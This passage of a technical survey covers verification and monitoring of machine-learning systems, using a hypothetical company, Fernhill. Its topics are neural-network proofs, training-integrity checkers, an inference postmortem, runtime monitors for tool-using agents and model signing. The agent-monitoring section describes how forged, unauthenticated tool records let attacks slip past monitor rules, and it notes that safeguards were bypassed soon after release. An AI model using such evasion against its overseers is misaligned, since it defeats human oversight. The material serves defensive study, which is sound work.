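| Intervals | 4 | Unknown |
| Linear bounds | 3 | Unknown |
| All four cases | 2 | Proved |

### Why exact answers can take so long

Two neurons give four cases, and n neurons can give 2ⁿ, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Practical tools use branch and bound, which computes bounds for a whole group of cases and splits the group only if the bounds are inconclusive. This often avoids nearly all the work, but no known method does so for every network.

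The work on Reluplex, an early verification tool, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin's *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. The proof uses 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses. For example, the clause "a or not b or c", with 1 for true and 0 for false, fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. The neuron max(0, b − a − c) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in every other. Adding up one such neuron per clause gives a network whose output is 0 exactly when all the clauses hold, and a few more neurons can exclude inputs between 0 and 1. A tool that quickly verified every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT problem, which nobody knows how to do.

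A tool that stops after computing bounds is sound in principle but incomplete, and returns either "proved" or "unknown". A complete tool keeps splitting until it has a proof or a counterexample, although it may run out of time first.

### What current tools can prove

An annual competition tests these tools on shared problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 25 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU.

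| Network | Weights | Property | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | Ten rules about which turn to advise | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small pixel changes keep the label | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small pixel changes keep the label | 129 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all pixels keep the label | 18 of 18 |

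A question counts as settled if the tool either proves the property or finds a counterexample, and 47 of the 186 aircraft results were counterexamples. The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winning tool settled every question about VGG-16 but only 62.5% of those about transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights. The proposers had removed the easiest transformer and CIFAR-100 questions, so the tool's success rate on ordinary questions would be higher.

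Verification tools can be wrong. One set contained 50 properties that were all false by construction, with counterexamples that are hard to find. Two tools reported proofs for 12 and 18 of them, respectively. The winning tool found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team had designed the set. Rounding also causes problems. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. When they accepted violations within a tolerance of one millionth, 19 of one tool's 190 reported proofs of CIFAR-100 properties counted as errors. They would eventually like tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, which would remove most of the tool from the trusted computing base.

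GPU memory is another limit, because bound propagation has to store the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds. In June 2026 Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods from large-scale training to spread this load across GPUs, and tested them on two. Dividing the calculation cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 GB for a network with about a billion weights in one very wide hidden layer. On deeper networks, however, this method had to use intervals in place of some linear bounds, and the looseness compounded. The output bounds moved by up to about 6 on a four-layer digit classifier and by up to 792 on a six-layer one.

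Splitting only the storage of the weights across GPUs left every bound identical to the last bit and cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks. It saved almost no memory in complete verification. For one CIFAR-100 classifier, the weights took about 95 MB, while the adjustable slopes of the linear bounds took more than 4 GB. Each GPU still held all the slopes, so although the tool proved the robustness property for this network, each GPU needed about as much memory as a single GPU would have needed alone.

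Fernhill's language model is a transformer with 7 billion weights, about fifty times as many as VGG-16. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and found a persistent gap in scaling to large, complex models. They list language models as a subject for future research. Ugare (2025), in *Provably reliable machine learning systems*, notes that changing a network normally means repeating the whole verification, and develops incremental methods to avoid this. Without such methods, Fernhill would need a new proof every time it retrained its adapter.

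### Violations that built-in constraints leave

Building a constraint into a model, as Dahlem and Vieira do with adapters, guarantees that constraint but may leave related ones unsatisfied. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, shows this with models that predict whether an earthquake will make the ground move sideways. The inputs are groundwater depth, slope, strength of shaking and distance to the nearest free face, such as a riverbank. The main model sums the outputs of 100 decision trees. The trees divide the possible inputs into a finite number of boxes with a constant output in each, so an SMT solver can check exactly whether the model obeys a rule.

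Kumar trained one version with monotonicity constraints, so that stronger shaking could never lower its predicted risk and deeper groundwater or greater distance from a free face could never raise it. The solver proved that the shaking constraint held for every input in the range studied. It also found inputs for which the model predicted movement with groundwater more than 5 metres deep, which one of Kumar's rules excluded. Another rule excluded movement more than 2.5 km from a free face under weak shaking, and the model broke it even on flat ground. The constraints did not prevent these violations because monotonicity fixes the direction of an effect but not its size. In one counterexample, being only 11 metres from a free face outweighed the deep groundwater.

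Testing could easily have missed some of these violations. For the version without constraints, Kumar tried 1.6 billion evenly spaced inputs and found no violation of the distance rule. The solver found one in 0.19 seconds, in a strip about 5 metres wide between the tested inputs.

The constraints also lowered the model's accuracy at the test sites from 82.5% to 69.3%. Another type of model, with constraints on all four inputs, satisfied every rule except the one about groundwater, but was only 67.2% accurate. Always predicting no movement would have been right at about 58% of the sites. Kumar points out that even full compliance would not show that the predictions match what the ground does, because the proof covers only the model.

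### Could proofs guarantee safe AI?

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending proofs from a system's outputs to their effects in the world. Their argument needs three premises:

1. A specification exists: someone can state mathematically which effects are acceptable.
2. The world model is right: a mathematical description correctly predicts the effects of the system's outputs, including how uncertain those predictions are.
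3. The proof scales: a program can show that the system meets the specification within the world model, or put a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

If all three hold, the system is safe in the real world to the stated probability.

The first argument for proofs is that testing is weak. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with early bridge building, when about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Proofs also suit parties who distrust each other, since each can check the proof independently. One proposed application is a shared data centre that has to respect compute caps and keep out unauthorised jobs.

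**The specification.** Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that never gives harmful advice, a property that nobody has formalised. Suppose Fernhill's assistant drafts a letter recommending ibuprofen. That advice may help one patient but injure another who has kidney disease, so the text alone does not determine whether it is harmful. A definition would have to cover the patient's health, what the patient does after reading the letter, and what would have happened without it. It would also need to settle cases on which doctors disagree. The developer could instead forbid advice that the model "believes" to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to identify a network's beliefs.

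Developers can formalise a substitute, and the 2025 competition included one. A language model converted sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and two small networks, each with about 4,000 weights, sorted these lists into two classes. One network dealt with medical safety and the other with questions about whether the user was talking to a machine. For each sentence, the tools had to prove or disprove that the network gave the right class everywhere in a box containing the sentence's computer-generated paraphrases. The winner settled all 1,080 cases, proving 433 and finding counterexamples for 647. The proofs are valid but fall far short of the original goal, because they cover a small filter rather than the chatbot, a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and the dataset's labels define the "right" class. Substitutes can also stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for them.

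Dalrymple and colleagues reply that developers can start with narrower properties, such as that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. They also say AI systems could help with broader properties by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict, and that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective. The narrow examples are convincing, but mainly because a list can define what is forbidden. The comparison with other approaches is weaker, since a doctor can reject a dangerous letter without a formal definition of harm.

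**The world model.** Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough by saying that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee helps over short periods but weakens quickly. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, it is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. The developer also needs evidence for ε. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) offers some support, citing research in which systems learned world models with measurable error. But Yu's survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), warns that accurate predictions are not enough for safety, because faults in observation, memory or execution can also lead to unsafe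 decisions.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This seems right, but such a model might be unreadable, and people have to be able to audit the one used in a proof. They acknowledge this tension for models of human behaviour and suggest allowing for a set of possible human reactions instead of predicting one. Widening that set makes the assumption safer but reduces what a developer can prove. Their strongest reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

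The competition results show that current tools are far from proving even simple properties of a large language model. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of the proving, while a simple program checks the proofs. AI provers have improved greatly since 2024, which makes this more plausible. But even a better prover cannot prove something false, and most of the sentence-filter questions had counterexamples.

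A more promising approach is to prove something about each output instead of the whole network. If a language model translates a program into another language, a tool can try to prove that the two programs behave identically, without analysing the model's weights. Fernhill could similarly check every dose in a draft letter against a table of permitted maximums and block the letter if one is too high. This would not rule out all harmful advice, but Fernhill can state the property exactly and check it for every letter.

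## Monitoring while training and serving run

A runtime monitor observes a computation as it happens, so it can catch an engineer who extends a run past the number of tokens in the configuration file. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) describes instrumentation that records what the running system does and a monitor that compares these observations with a rule and returns a verdict. The verdict can trigger an alarm or stop the job. Unlike a static check, which covers every run that a program could have, a monitor has evidence only about the current run up to the present step.

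### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules this limitation excludes. Schneider treats a program as the set S of all its possible executions, and each execution σ as a sequence of steps. A policy can be any condition on S. But a monitor that works by stopping a program before a forbidden step doesn't know what the program would have done next, or what it would have done on other inputs. It can therefore enforce a policy only if the policy has the form

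for all σ in S, p(σ),

where p is a test on one execution alone. Every violation must also become final after a finite number of steps. If σ[..i] stands for the first i steps of σ, then

if p(σ) is false, p(σ[..i]) is false for some i, and no continuation makes it true again.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and they require that nothing bad has happened so far. "Fernhill's run never processes more than 5 billion tokens" is an example. The monitor keeps a running total, which has to survive crashes and restarts, and stops the job before the batch that would exceed the limit. It could also compare each batch's hash with a committed list and stop the job at the first batch whose hash isn't on the list.

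"Fernhill eventually deletes every prompt" is not a safety property, because however long a prompt has been on disk, Fernhill could still delete it later. Schneider discusses the same problem for access to a shared resource and solves it by setting a maximum waiting time. "Fernhill deletes every prompt within an hour" is a safety property, because if a prompt is still on disk after 61 minutes, nothing can undo the violation. Basin (2012) refines the theory by distinguishing actions that a monitor can stop from actions that it can only observe. A monitor can block a write to disk but can't stop the clock, so it would have to delete the prompt itself or report that Fernhill missed the deadline.

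The privacy claim also requires that one customer's answer not depend on another customer's prompt. No single run can show this, because the test is to compare the answer with one from a second run in which the other customer typed something else. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that implies this one, such as never putting two customers' requests in the same batch or letting them share a cache. The stricter rule would also forbid harmless sharing and lose most of the savings from batching. Ordinary batching already breaks the original rule if it is read literally, because other customers' requests can change the rounding.

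Schneider's theorem shows that every property a monitor can enforce is a safety property, but some safety properties can't be enforced by any monitor. The claim that no undeclared training step has occurred is a safety property, because any violation happens at a particular step. But the monitor would have to observe every step on all 256 GPUs, and a cloud operator could run a job where the monitor can't observe it. Physical sensors are one way to narrow this gap in coverage.

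### Invariants checked at every training step

In 2022 developers trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. They split most layers among GPUs but kept full copies of some small layers on several of them. Because of a bug, the optimiser limited very large gradients for these small layers on only one GPU, so copies that should have stayed identical drifted apart. Training didn't crash, the loss looked normal, and the developers took 10 days to notice the problem.

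Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, studied 88 silent errors like this one. User code caused 32% of them and the training framework another 32%. Mathematical operations and hardware caused 12% each, and most of the rest came from compilers. Because the causes vary, a tool that checks for one kind of bug will miss most of these errors.

TrainCheck checks invariants, which are rules that should hold throughout training. In BLOOM's case, the invariant is that all copies of a weight are equal. Frameworks change too quickly for people to write such rules by hand, so TrainCheck infers them from short runs of trusted example programs. It records function calls and changes to the model and optimiser, keeping a hash of each tensor instead of its values. It then generates candidate rules from templates, such as "these two values are always equal" or "this call always happens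 during that one". For each candidate, it looks for a condition that separates the cases where the rule holds from those where it fails, and drops the candidate if it finds none.

The search for conditions lets TrainCheck keep rules that usually fail. In the example run for BLOOM, the candidate rule "weights on different GPUs are equal" failed 38 times for every time it held, because most weights were split across GPUs rather than copied. A tool that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it. TrainCheck found that the rule held whenever a label marked the weight as unsplit, and kept it with that condition. The example run used two GPUs, but the rule applies to a run on hundreds.

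Jiang and colleagues tested the tool by reproducing 20 real errors. TrainCheck detected 18 of them, each within one step of the fault first taking effect. Detectors based on signals such as loss and accuracy found only two, both in runs where the model had stopped learning, and shape checkers found one. In the BLOOM reproduction, the faulty code first took effect in step 2 and TrainCheck reported it in step 3. A difference of 10⁻⁸ in a single number triggers the alarm because the two hashes no longer match.

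One of the two errors TrainCheck missed was a miscalculated number of steps that ended training early. Fernhill's training claim includes the number of steps, so Fernhill would need a separate counter for it. TrainCheck also covers only Python code, not the low-level GPU programs that do much of the arithmetic. It can only learn rules about features that its examples use, and of 15 available tutorials for one framework, only one trained a mixture-of-experts model.

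With 100 rules active, TrainCheck usually slowed realistic jobs by less than 2%. Its false-positive rate on programs without known bugs stayed below 2% when it learned from five or six examples. Developers still have to sort through the reported violations after an alarm. For one real fault, 48 of the 100 violations TrainCheck reported were irrelevant.

### Independent references and measured noise

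When a framework first supports a new model, all runs of that model use the same new code, so rules inferred from those runs may include any mistake in the code. Amazon's *Plumbline* avoids this by comparing each part of training with a reference that the code under test did not produce. The references include the model's official release files, its original weights, results that follow from a formula, and independent recalculations. Most checks use short runs of the real training command before the long run starts, so a fault wastes minutes or hours of machine time instead of weeks.

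Plumbline requires an exact match for the many parts of training that have one correct result. Every row of training data must produce the same tokens as it would with the official tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Before loading a model, the tool sets every weight to the special value "not a number", so any weight the loader skips is easy to find. To test exporting, it trains for one step with a learning rate of zero. That step should leave the weights unchanged, so the exported weights must match the originals bit for bit.

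A training step involves rounding, so its gradients can't match a reference exactly. Plumbline runs one step on the model's first layers, using the released weights, both in the framework and in the model's own reference implementation. The reference runs on an ordinary processor in 32-bit arithmetic and handles each document separately, so it shares none of the framework's GPU programs or its way of dividing the work. For each group of layers, such as attention or the experts, the relative error is

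s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖,

where g is the framework's gradient, g_ref is the reference gradient, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). Plumbline then measures how large s can be without any fault. The run-to-run floor F₁ is the error between two runs of the same unchanged recipe. The precision floor F₂ is the error between the reference run in 16-bit and in 32-bit arithmetic. A layer group fails if

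s > 4 × max(F₁, F₂).

If F₁ were 0.2% and F₂ were 0.5%, for example, the group would fail above 2%.

Amazon's team examined these checks for three models on three frameworks. In runs without a known defect, the unchanged recipe's error never exceeded 3.44 times the larger floor. Steps that had a known defect and failed the check were at 4.35 times or more. The threshold of 4 falls narrowly between these values. The 4.35 figure includes only defects that the check caught, so it doesn't show how many smaller ones passed.

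Plumbline also tests some of its own checks, because a tolerance can hide a fault. Where a bound might be too loose to catch a particular fault, the tool inserts that fault into a copy of the input, and the check passes only if it detects the fault. A comparison that can't finish counts as inconclusive. A coding agent chooses and runs the checks, but fixed rules decide the results and a person confirms each problem.

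In September and October 2026, the team applied Plumbline to 13 combinations of five mixture-of-experts models and three frameworks. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent.

| What goes wrong | Problems | Silent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training uses the wrong tokens, or the loss covers the wrong ones | 12 | 11 | The loss left out the token that ends a reply, so the model did not learn when to stop |
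| Layers fail when the framework splits them, packs documents together or uses other GPU programs | 14 | 6 | Some weights received eight times their correct gradient |
| Failures appear only at certain text lengths | 9 | 1 | Memory use grew with the square of the text's length, and the run stopped at step 2 |
| Optimiser updates disappear or go wrong | 7 | 4 | 92% of sampled weights that should have changed kept their old values |
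| A resumed run starts from a different state | 5 | 5 | The optimiser lost count of its steps |
| Converting the model's files changes the model | 10 | 5 | Loading swapped rows and columns in one matrix of each of 32 experts |
| Jobs on several machines hang or do not start | 4 | 0 | Every GPU was busy, but the first step never finished |

Of the 61 causes, 27 were in libraries that the frameworks depend on. A developer could therefore review its training program carefully and still train the wrong model after a library update.

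### Why a falling loss is weak evidence

The loss covers only the tokens that the model receives, so it can fall steadily even if they are the wrong tokens. The optimiser also keeps lowering the loss when part of the model is broken. In the case of the 32 experts, training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. The loss then fell, and the run passed Plumbline's whole-run checks, which test whether training is stable but don't check the value of the loss. A shape checker couldn't have caught the mistake either, because the matrices were square.

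Rounding kept 92% of the weights from changing, but the loss still looked normal. The run stored its weights in BF16, a 16-bit format, and used a learning rate of 0.000005. With an optimiser like Adam, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.000005 rounds back to the original value. Only weights smaller than about 0.002 could change.

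At least 16 of the 32 silent problems were in runs that passed the whole-run checks. Those checks found 21 problems before any other part of the scan, but only one of them was silent. Comparisons of individual parts with a reference found 29 of the 32 silent problems first. People can also miss a problem that is visible in the loss. Jiang and colleagues mention that during the training of BloombergGPT, a financial language model, the loss stopped improving for seven days before a developer noticed.

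For Fernhill, the faults in resuming a run matter most, because a verifier who reruns part of the training has to start from a saved state. In one model, the optimiser did not restore its step count, and the loss after resuming differed from an uninterrupted run's by up to 3.7%, compared with at most 0.02% between repeated uninterrupted runs. A verifier could easily mistake the larger difference for fraud, so Fernhill would benefit from testing its saved states before committing to them.

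When a new model has no reference implementation, Plumbline can't check its layers, and running a single step through the first layers can't reveal faults that appear only in the full model or after many steps. Both Plumbline and TrainCheck also rely on the developer wanting to find mistakes. Fernhill could switch either tool off or edit its results, so an outside verifier would need separate evidence that the checks ran on the real job.

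### Faults in a model that is already in service

Since the 1940s, programmers have used assertions, which are conditions that a program tests while it runs. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan et al., 2020) adapted them to machine learning. A model assertion is a function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious an apparent error is. For example, an assertion can flag a car that vanishes from one frame of a video and reappears in the next. The assertions tested in the paper took at most 60 lines of code each, and 88–100% of the cases they flagged were real errors. The model had made some of these errors with high confidence, so a monitor based on the model's own uncertainty would have missed them.

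An assertion can catch a particular mistake, but an output that passes may still be wrong. Nobody can write down what makes every answer correct, so Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend monitoring substitutes for correctness, such as how much an input differs from the training data, and add that developers have to test the monitors too. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, reviewed 94 studies of monitoring and stress that some changes in the data are harmless and some failures cause no detectable change. A flu outbreak could change the letters that clinics request without making Fernhill's model any worse, while a server fault could corrupt the answers to ordinary requests. Alarms that ignore this context go off too often, and engineers stop paying attention to them.

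Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults that had made its Claude models worse for some users over the previous weeks. The first began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change to traffic distribution sent more requests to the wrong servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first one, so some users were affected much more than others.

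A wrong setting on 25 August sometimes gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai characters in an English answer. At about the same time, new code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token from consideration. Engineers thought they had fixed the cause, so they removed a December 2024 workaround that had been hiding the bug. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes, and turning debugging tools on or off could make it appear or disappear.

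Anthropic tested its models and released changes to small groups first, but neither step revealed the problems. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so its test scores hardly changed. The faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, and the rise in complaints did not point to one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them to the traffic change.

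A test can easily miss a fault as rare as the first one was in early August. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, a 500-question test will run into it about four times, which can lower the score by at most about 0.8 percentage points. For a model that answers 80% of questions correctly, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, and reducing that to 0.2 points would take about 40,000 questions. Checking a rule directly would have been far more sensitive, because "short requests never go to long-text servers" is a safety property that a monitor could check for every request.

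Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, which made the investigation harder because they often couldn't examine the answers that had gone wrong. Fernhill would have the same difficulty if it kept its privacy claim. Some checks avoid this problem because they don't require storing prompts. Checking the routing rule requires only the length of a request and the type of server, and a check for unexpected alphabets could run as the answer leaves the server and store only a count. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters, and it planned to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

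A server setting and a compiler caused two of the incident's three faults, so a fingerprint of the weights could have matched throughout. If Fernhill's identity claim is that clinics get the model the laboratory evaluated, it should cover the software that chooses the tokens as well as the weights.

### Agents that use tools

An AI agent can call tools to send messages, move money or delete files, and these calls are clear events that a monitor can check. Schneider's example of an enforceable rule forbids a program to send anything after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. This rule would be too crude for Fernhill, because an assistant that reads patients' records and then sends letters would constantly break it. A useful rule has to depend on who approved the letter or where the recipient's address came from.

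Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested such rules. They wrote them in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. One rule is

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a)),

where □ means "at every point" and ◆ means "at some earlier point". In words, no destructive action may happen without earlier approval. Four similar rules covered disabling protections, moving money, sending data out and operating devices or changing settings. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs through an existing monitoring program, without running any agent.

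| Recorded runs | Share on which at least one rule fired |
|---|---|
| 483 chains of individually harmless-looking calls that end in harm | 71.8% |
| 1,931 successful attacks on an agent using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model | 70.1% |
| 123 ordinary runs of the same agent | 29.3% |

A system that blocked 29% of ordinary work would be unusable, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend the general rules only for choosing runs that a person should review. The false alarms arose because the records lacked information that the rules needed, not because the logic was wrong. Two independently developed monitors and a version with a machine-checked proof of correctness flagged exactly the same 347 chains. No record had real timestamps, and none of the GPT-4o agent's runs contained an approval, so in practice the rules flagged every action of a risky type. In banking tasks they flagged 97.4% of successful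 attacks but also 79.2% of ordinary runs, because ordinary customers move money too.

Those runs could not have contained an approval, because the user sent only one message, at the start. In another collection, where the instructions required the agent to ask before changing anything, 52.5% of 1,980 runs included permission before the change. Fernhill would therefore have to design its assistant so that a clinician can approve a letter, and then record the approval. With real timestamps, a rule could also require consent from within the last 24 hours. Kekatos and colleagues showed that the monitor handles such time limits correctly, but only on logs they had written themselves.

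More specific records made the rules more precise. One rule flagged a payment only if the recipient had never appeared in the customer's earlier account data. Compared with flagging every payment, this reduced the share of ordinary banking runs that raised an alarm from 44.0% to 24.0%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The comparison included only 25 ordinary banking runs, but the improvement also held in a pooled test of 700 runs from many models.

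However, a monitor that relies on unauthenticated records can be misled. When Kekatos and colleagues tested manipulated records, the payment rule and a similar rule for email missed at least 94% of the runs they would otherwise have flagged. They then changed the rules to trust a recipient only if the information came from the reply to a lookup the agent actually made. This stopped all the manipulation they tested without changing the rates of detection or false alarms. The original and improved rules gave identical results on unmanipulated records, so a test without an adversary would not have revealed the weakness.

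The improved rules still depend on the tool that answers the lookup, so the monitor will accept false information if an attacker controls that tool or can forge the lookup. Signed records would make forgery harder, but a compromised tool could sign false answers too. Rules about actions also can't check the content of a letter to the patient. In a collection of runs where the harm was often in the text itself, such as unsafe advice, the five general rules flagged only 23.6% of unsafe runs and also flagged 16.3% of safe ones.

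## Records of where data, code and models came from

Provenance is a record of who made an artefact and which data, code and earlier models they used. False records can mislead a clinic that relies on a model's provenance as easily as they can mislead a monitor. Suppose Fernhill gives its clinics a signed file describing how it trained its adapter. A clinic has to establish three things, and a valid signature helps only with the first.

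| Property | How to check it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic: Fernhill signed the record | Verify the signature with Fernhill's public key | Someone else may have used Fernhill's private key |
| Bound: the record belongs to this model | Hash the model's files and compare the result with the record | The account of the training may be false |
| True: the training happened as described | Compare the record with evidence from the training itself | The evidence may cover only part of the run |

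### Making and checking a signed record

Fernhill first hashes the model. A model usually consists of many files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokeniser, and a changed tokeniser can alter the answers even if the weights stay the same. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature covers a list of every file's hash. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains the format.

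Next, Fernhill describes how it made the model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a training record should contain: the datasets and how the run sampled them, the training code, the software libraries, the main settings and random seeds, the type of hardware, the start and end times, and hashes of the logs and outputs. Fernhill would also need to include its base model's hash.

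In-toto, an open framework for signed claims about software, provides a common format for such descriptions. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that each statement has one or more subjects, a predicate type and a predicate. In Fernhill's statement, the subject is the adapter's name and hash, the type is "training record", and the predicate is the list of data, code and settings. Because Fernhill signs the hash as part of the statement, the check fails if anyone attaches the statement to a different model.

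Fernhill then signs the statement. It can use Sigstore, a free signing service, to avoid having to keep the same key secret for years. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes, the publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate, and signs the file. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log called Rekor.

Anyone can add to this log, and because it uses a Merkle tree, outside observers can detect whether an old entry has been changed or deleted. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) stresses that being in the log doesn't make an entry trustworthy. A thief who takes over Fernhill's account can sign a bad model and log it like any other. But the thief can't hide the entry, so Fernhill can discover the theft by watching the log for signatures it didn't make, and the log loses most of its value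 if nobody watches it.

Finally, whoever loads the model hashes the files, compares the hashes with the signed list and verifies the signature. They also have to specify whose signature they expect, because an impostor can produce a valid signature in their own name. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads its AI working group, says that several accounts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offer Llama models, but only one belongs to Meta. Fernhill's clinics never load the model themselves, so they would need separate evidence of which model answers their requests.

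### Build levels, ingredient lists and adoption

How far a record can be trusted depends on who could have written or altered it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets levels of trust for records of software builds, which turn source code into a package. According to SLSA's *Build*, level 1 requires only that a record exists, and forging one is easy. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record. At level 3, the service must also prevent builds from influencing one another and keep the signing key out of reach of customers' code.

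A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components, usually in the CycloneDX or SPDX format. If a dataset turns out to contain stolen records, such lists can show which products used it. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidelines on the minimum contents of these lists for AI systems. The contents include each model's hash, lineage and training methods; each dataset's hash, origin and licence; and the list author's signature. The guidelines are voluntary, and the group considers such a list insufficient without other security tools. An author who doesn't have the model's files should enter the hash as unknown, so a list can follow the guidelines without a hash tying it to particular model files.

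Adoption is further along for ordinary software than for models. The large software distributors Homebrew, Maven Central and PyPI (the main source of Python packages) have adopted in-toto statements signed with Sigstore, according to Sigstore's blog. But only 17% of uploads to PyPI in 2025 included a signed statement, according to its review of the year (PyPI, 2025). In-toto's *Adopters* includes Datadog and SolarWinds. Among model publishers, NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Maruseac says that Kaggle's upload software now signs models automatically and that Kaggle verifies the signatures.

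Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. *modelDNA* (2026) describes the site's record of which model came from which as almost entirely an honour system. Publishers may leave the base-model field empty, and nobody verifies what they enter. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 152,246 models that had at least one "like" or were ancestors of such a model. They could link only 39,942 of them, about 26%, to an identifiable training dataset, even counting datasets that an ancestor had declared.

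### Deciding whether to admit a model

Records protect a company only if it acts on them. Tan and colleagues propose an admission gate, a program that examines every outside model, dataset or package before it reaches the machines used for training or serving. The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures and in-toto statements, and scans for malicious code. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the artefact and records the reasons.

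In one example, a team downloads a checkpoint (a file of saved weights) and a tokeniser from a public hub for further training. The checkpoint is unsigned, and its format allows a file to run code on the machine that loads it. Without loading the checkpoint, the gate extracts and scans any embedded scripts, then quarantines the checkpoint because the evidence is insufficient. The gate's report lists the missing claims and possible remedies, such as repackaging the weights in a safe format or supplying a signature.

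The team may also have a sandbox, an isolated machine for opening suspicious files. If the checkpoint tries to contact an outside server when it loads there, the gate blocks it. If the publisher supplies a signed copy in a safe format and the scan finds nothing, a reasonable policy would allow it. The safe format protects the machine that loads the file, while the signature identifies the publisher, so a company that accepts either one alone gets only that protection.

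Tan and colleagues present a design and an evaluation plan but no results yet. They plan to measure coverage as the share of steps in simulated attacks at which at least one of the gate's rules fires. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100%, so their planned test on harmless files is just as important. Public hubs have so little documentation that a strict gate could quarantine most of what engineers want to use, and engineers might start approving exceptions without reading the reports.

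### When the signed file is not the file that runs

A publisher typically signs a model's full-precision weights, but many people run a compressed copy that someone else made. This compression, called quantization, divides the weights into blocks and stores each weight as a small whole number times a scale shared by the block. With a scale of 0.1, for example, the weights 0.11, 0.19 and 0.32 become 1, 2 and 3. The compressed file has a different hash, so the original signature does not cover it.

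Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a signature from the person who made the copy would prove only where the copy came from. A dishonest converter could sign an altered copy. To show that the copy is faithful, a verifier has to repeat the conversion from the signed weights and get the same hash.

Rounding can prevent this even when everyone is honest. The conversion program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error in each block. On some processors, the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice. The tiny difference can lead the program to choose another scale, which changes the stored numbers.

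Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of compressed models in GGUF, a common format. None recorded the compiler settings and hardware used for the conversion, partly because the format has no field for them. For 148 repositories, the source weights and any calibration data appeared to be available, so the missing record was the only obstacle to rebuilding the files. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories. The details on the model pages were enough to reproduce one. When Liu and Tsai also supplied the exact number format of each tensor and the right compiler setting, seven files matched the originals bit for bit on an x86 processor and five did on an ARM processor.

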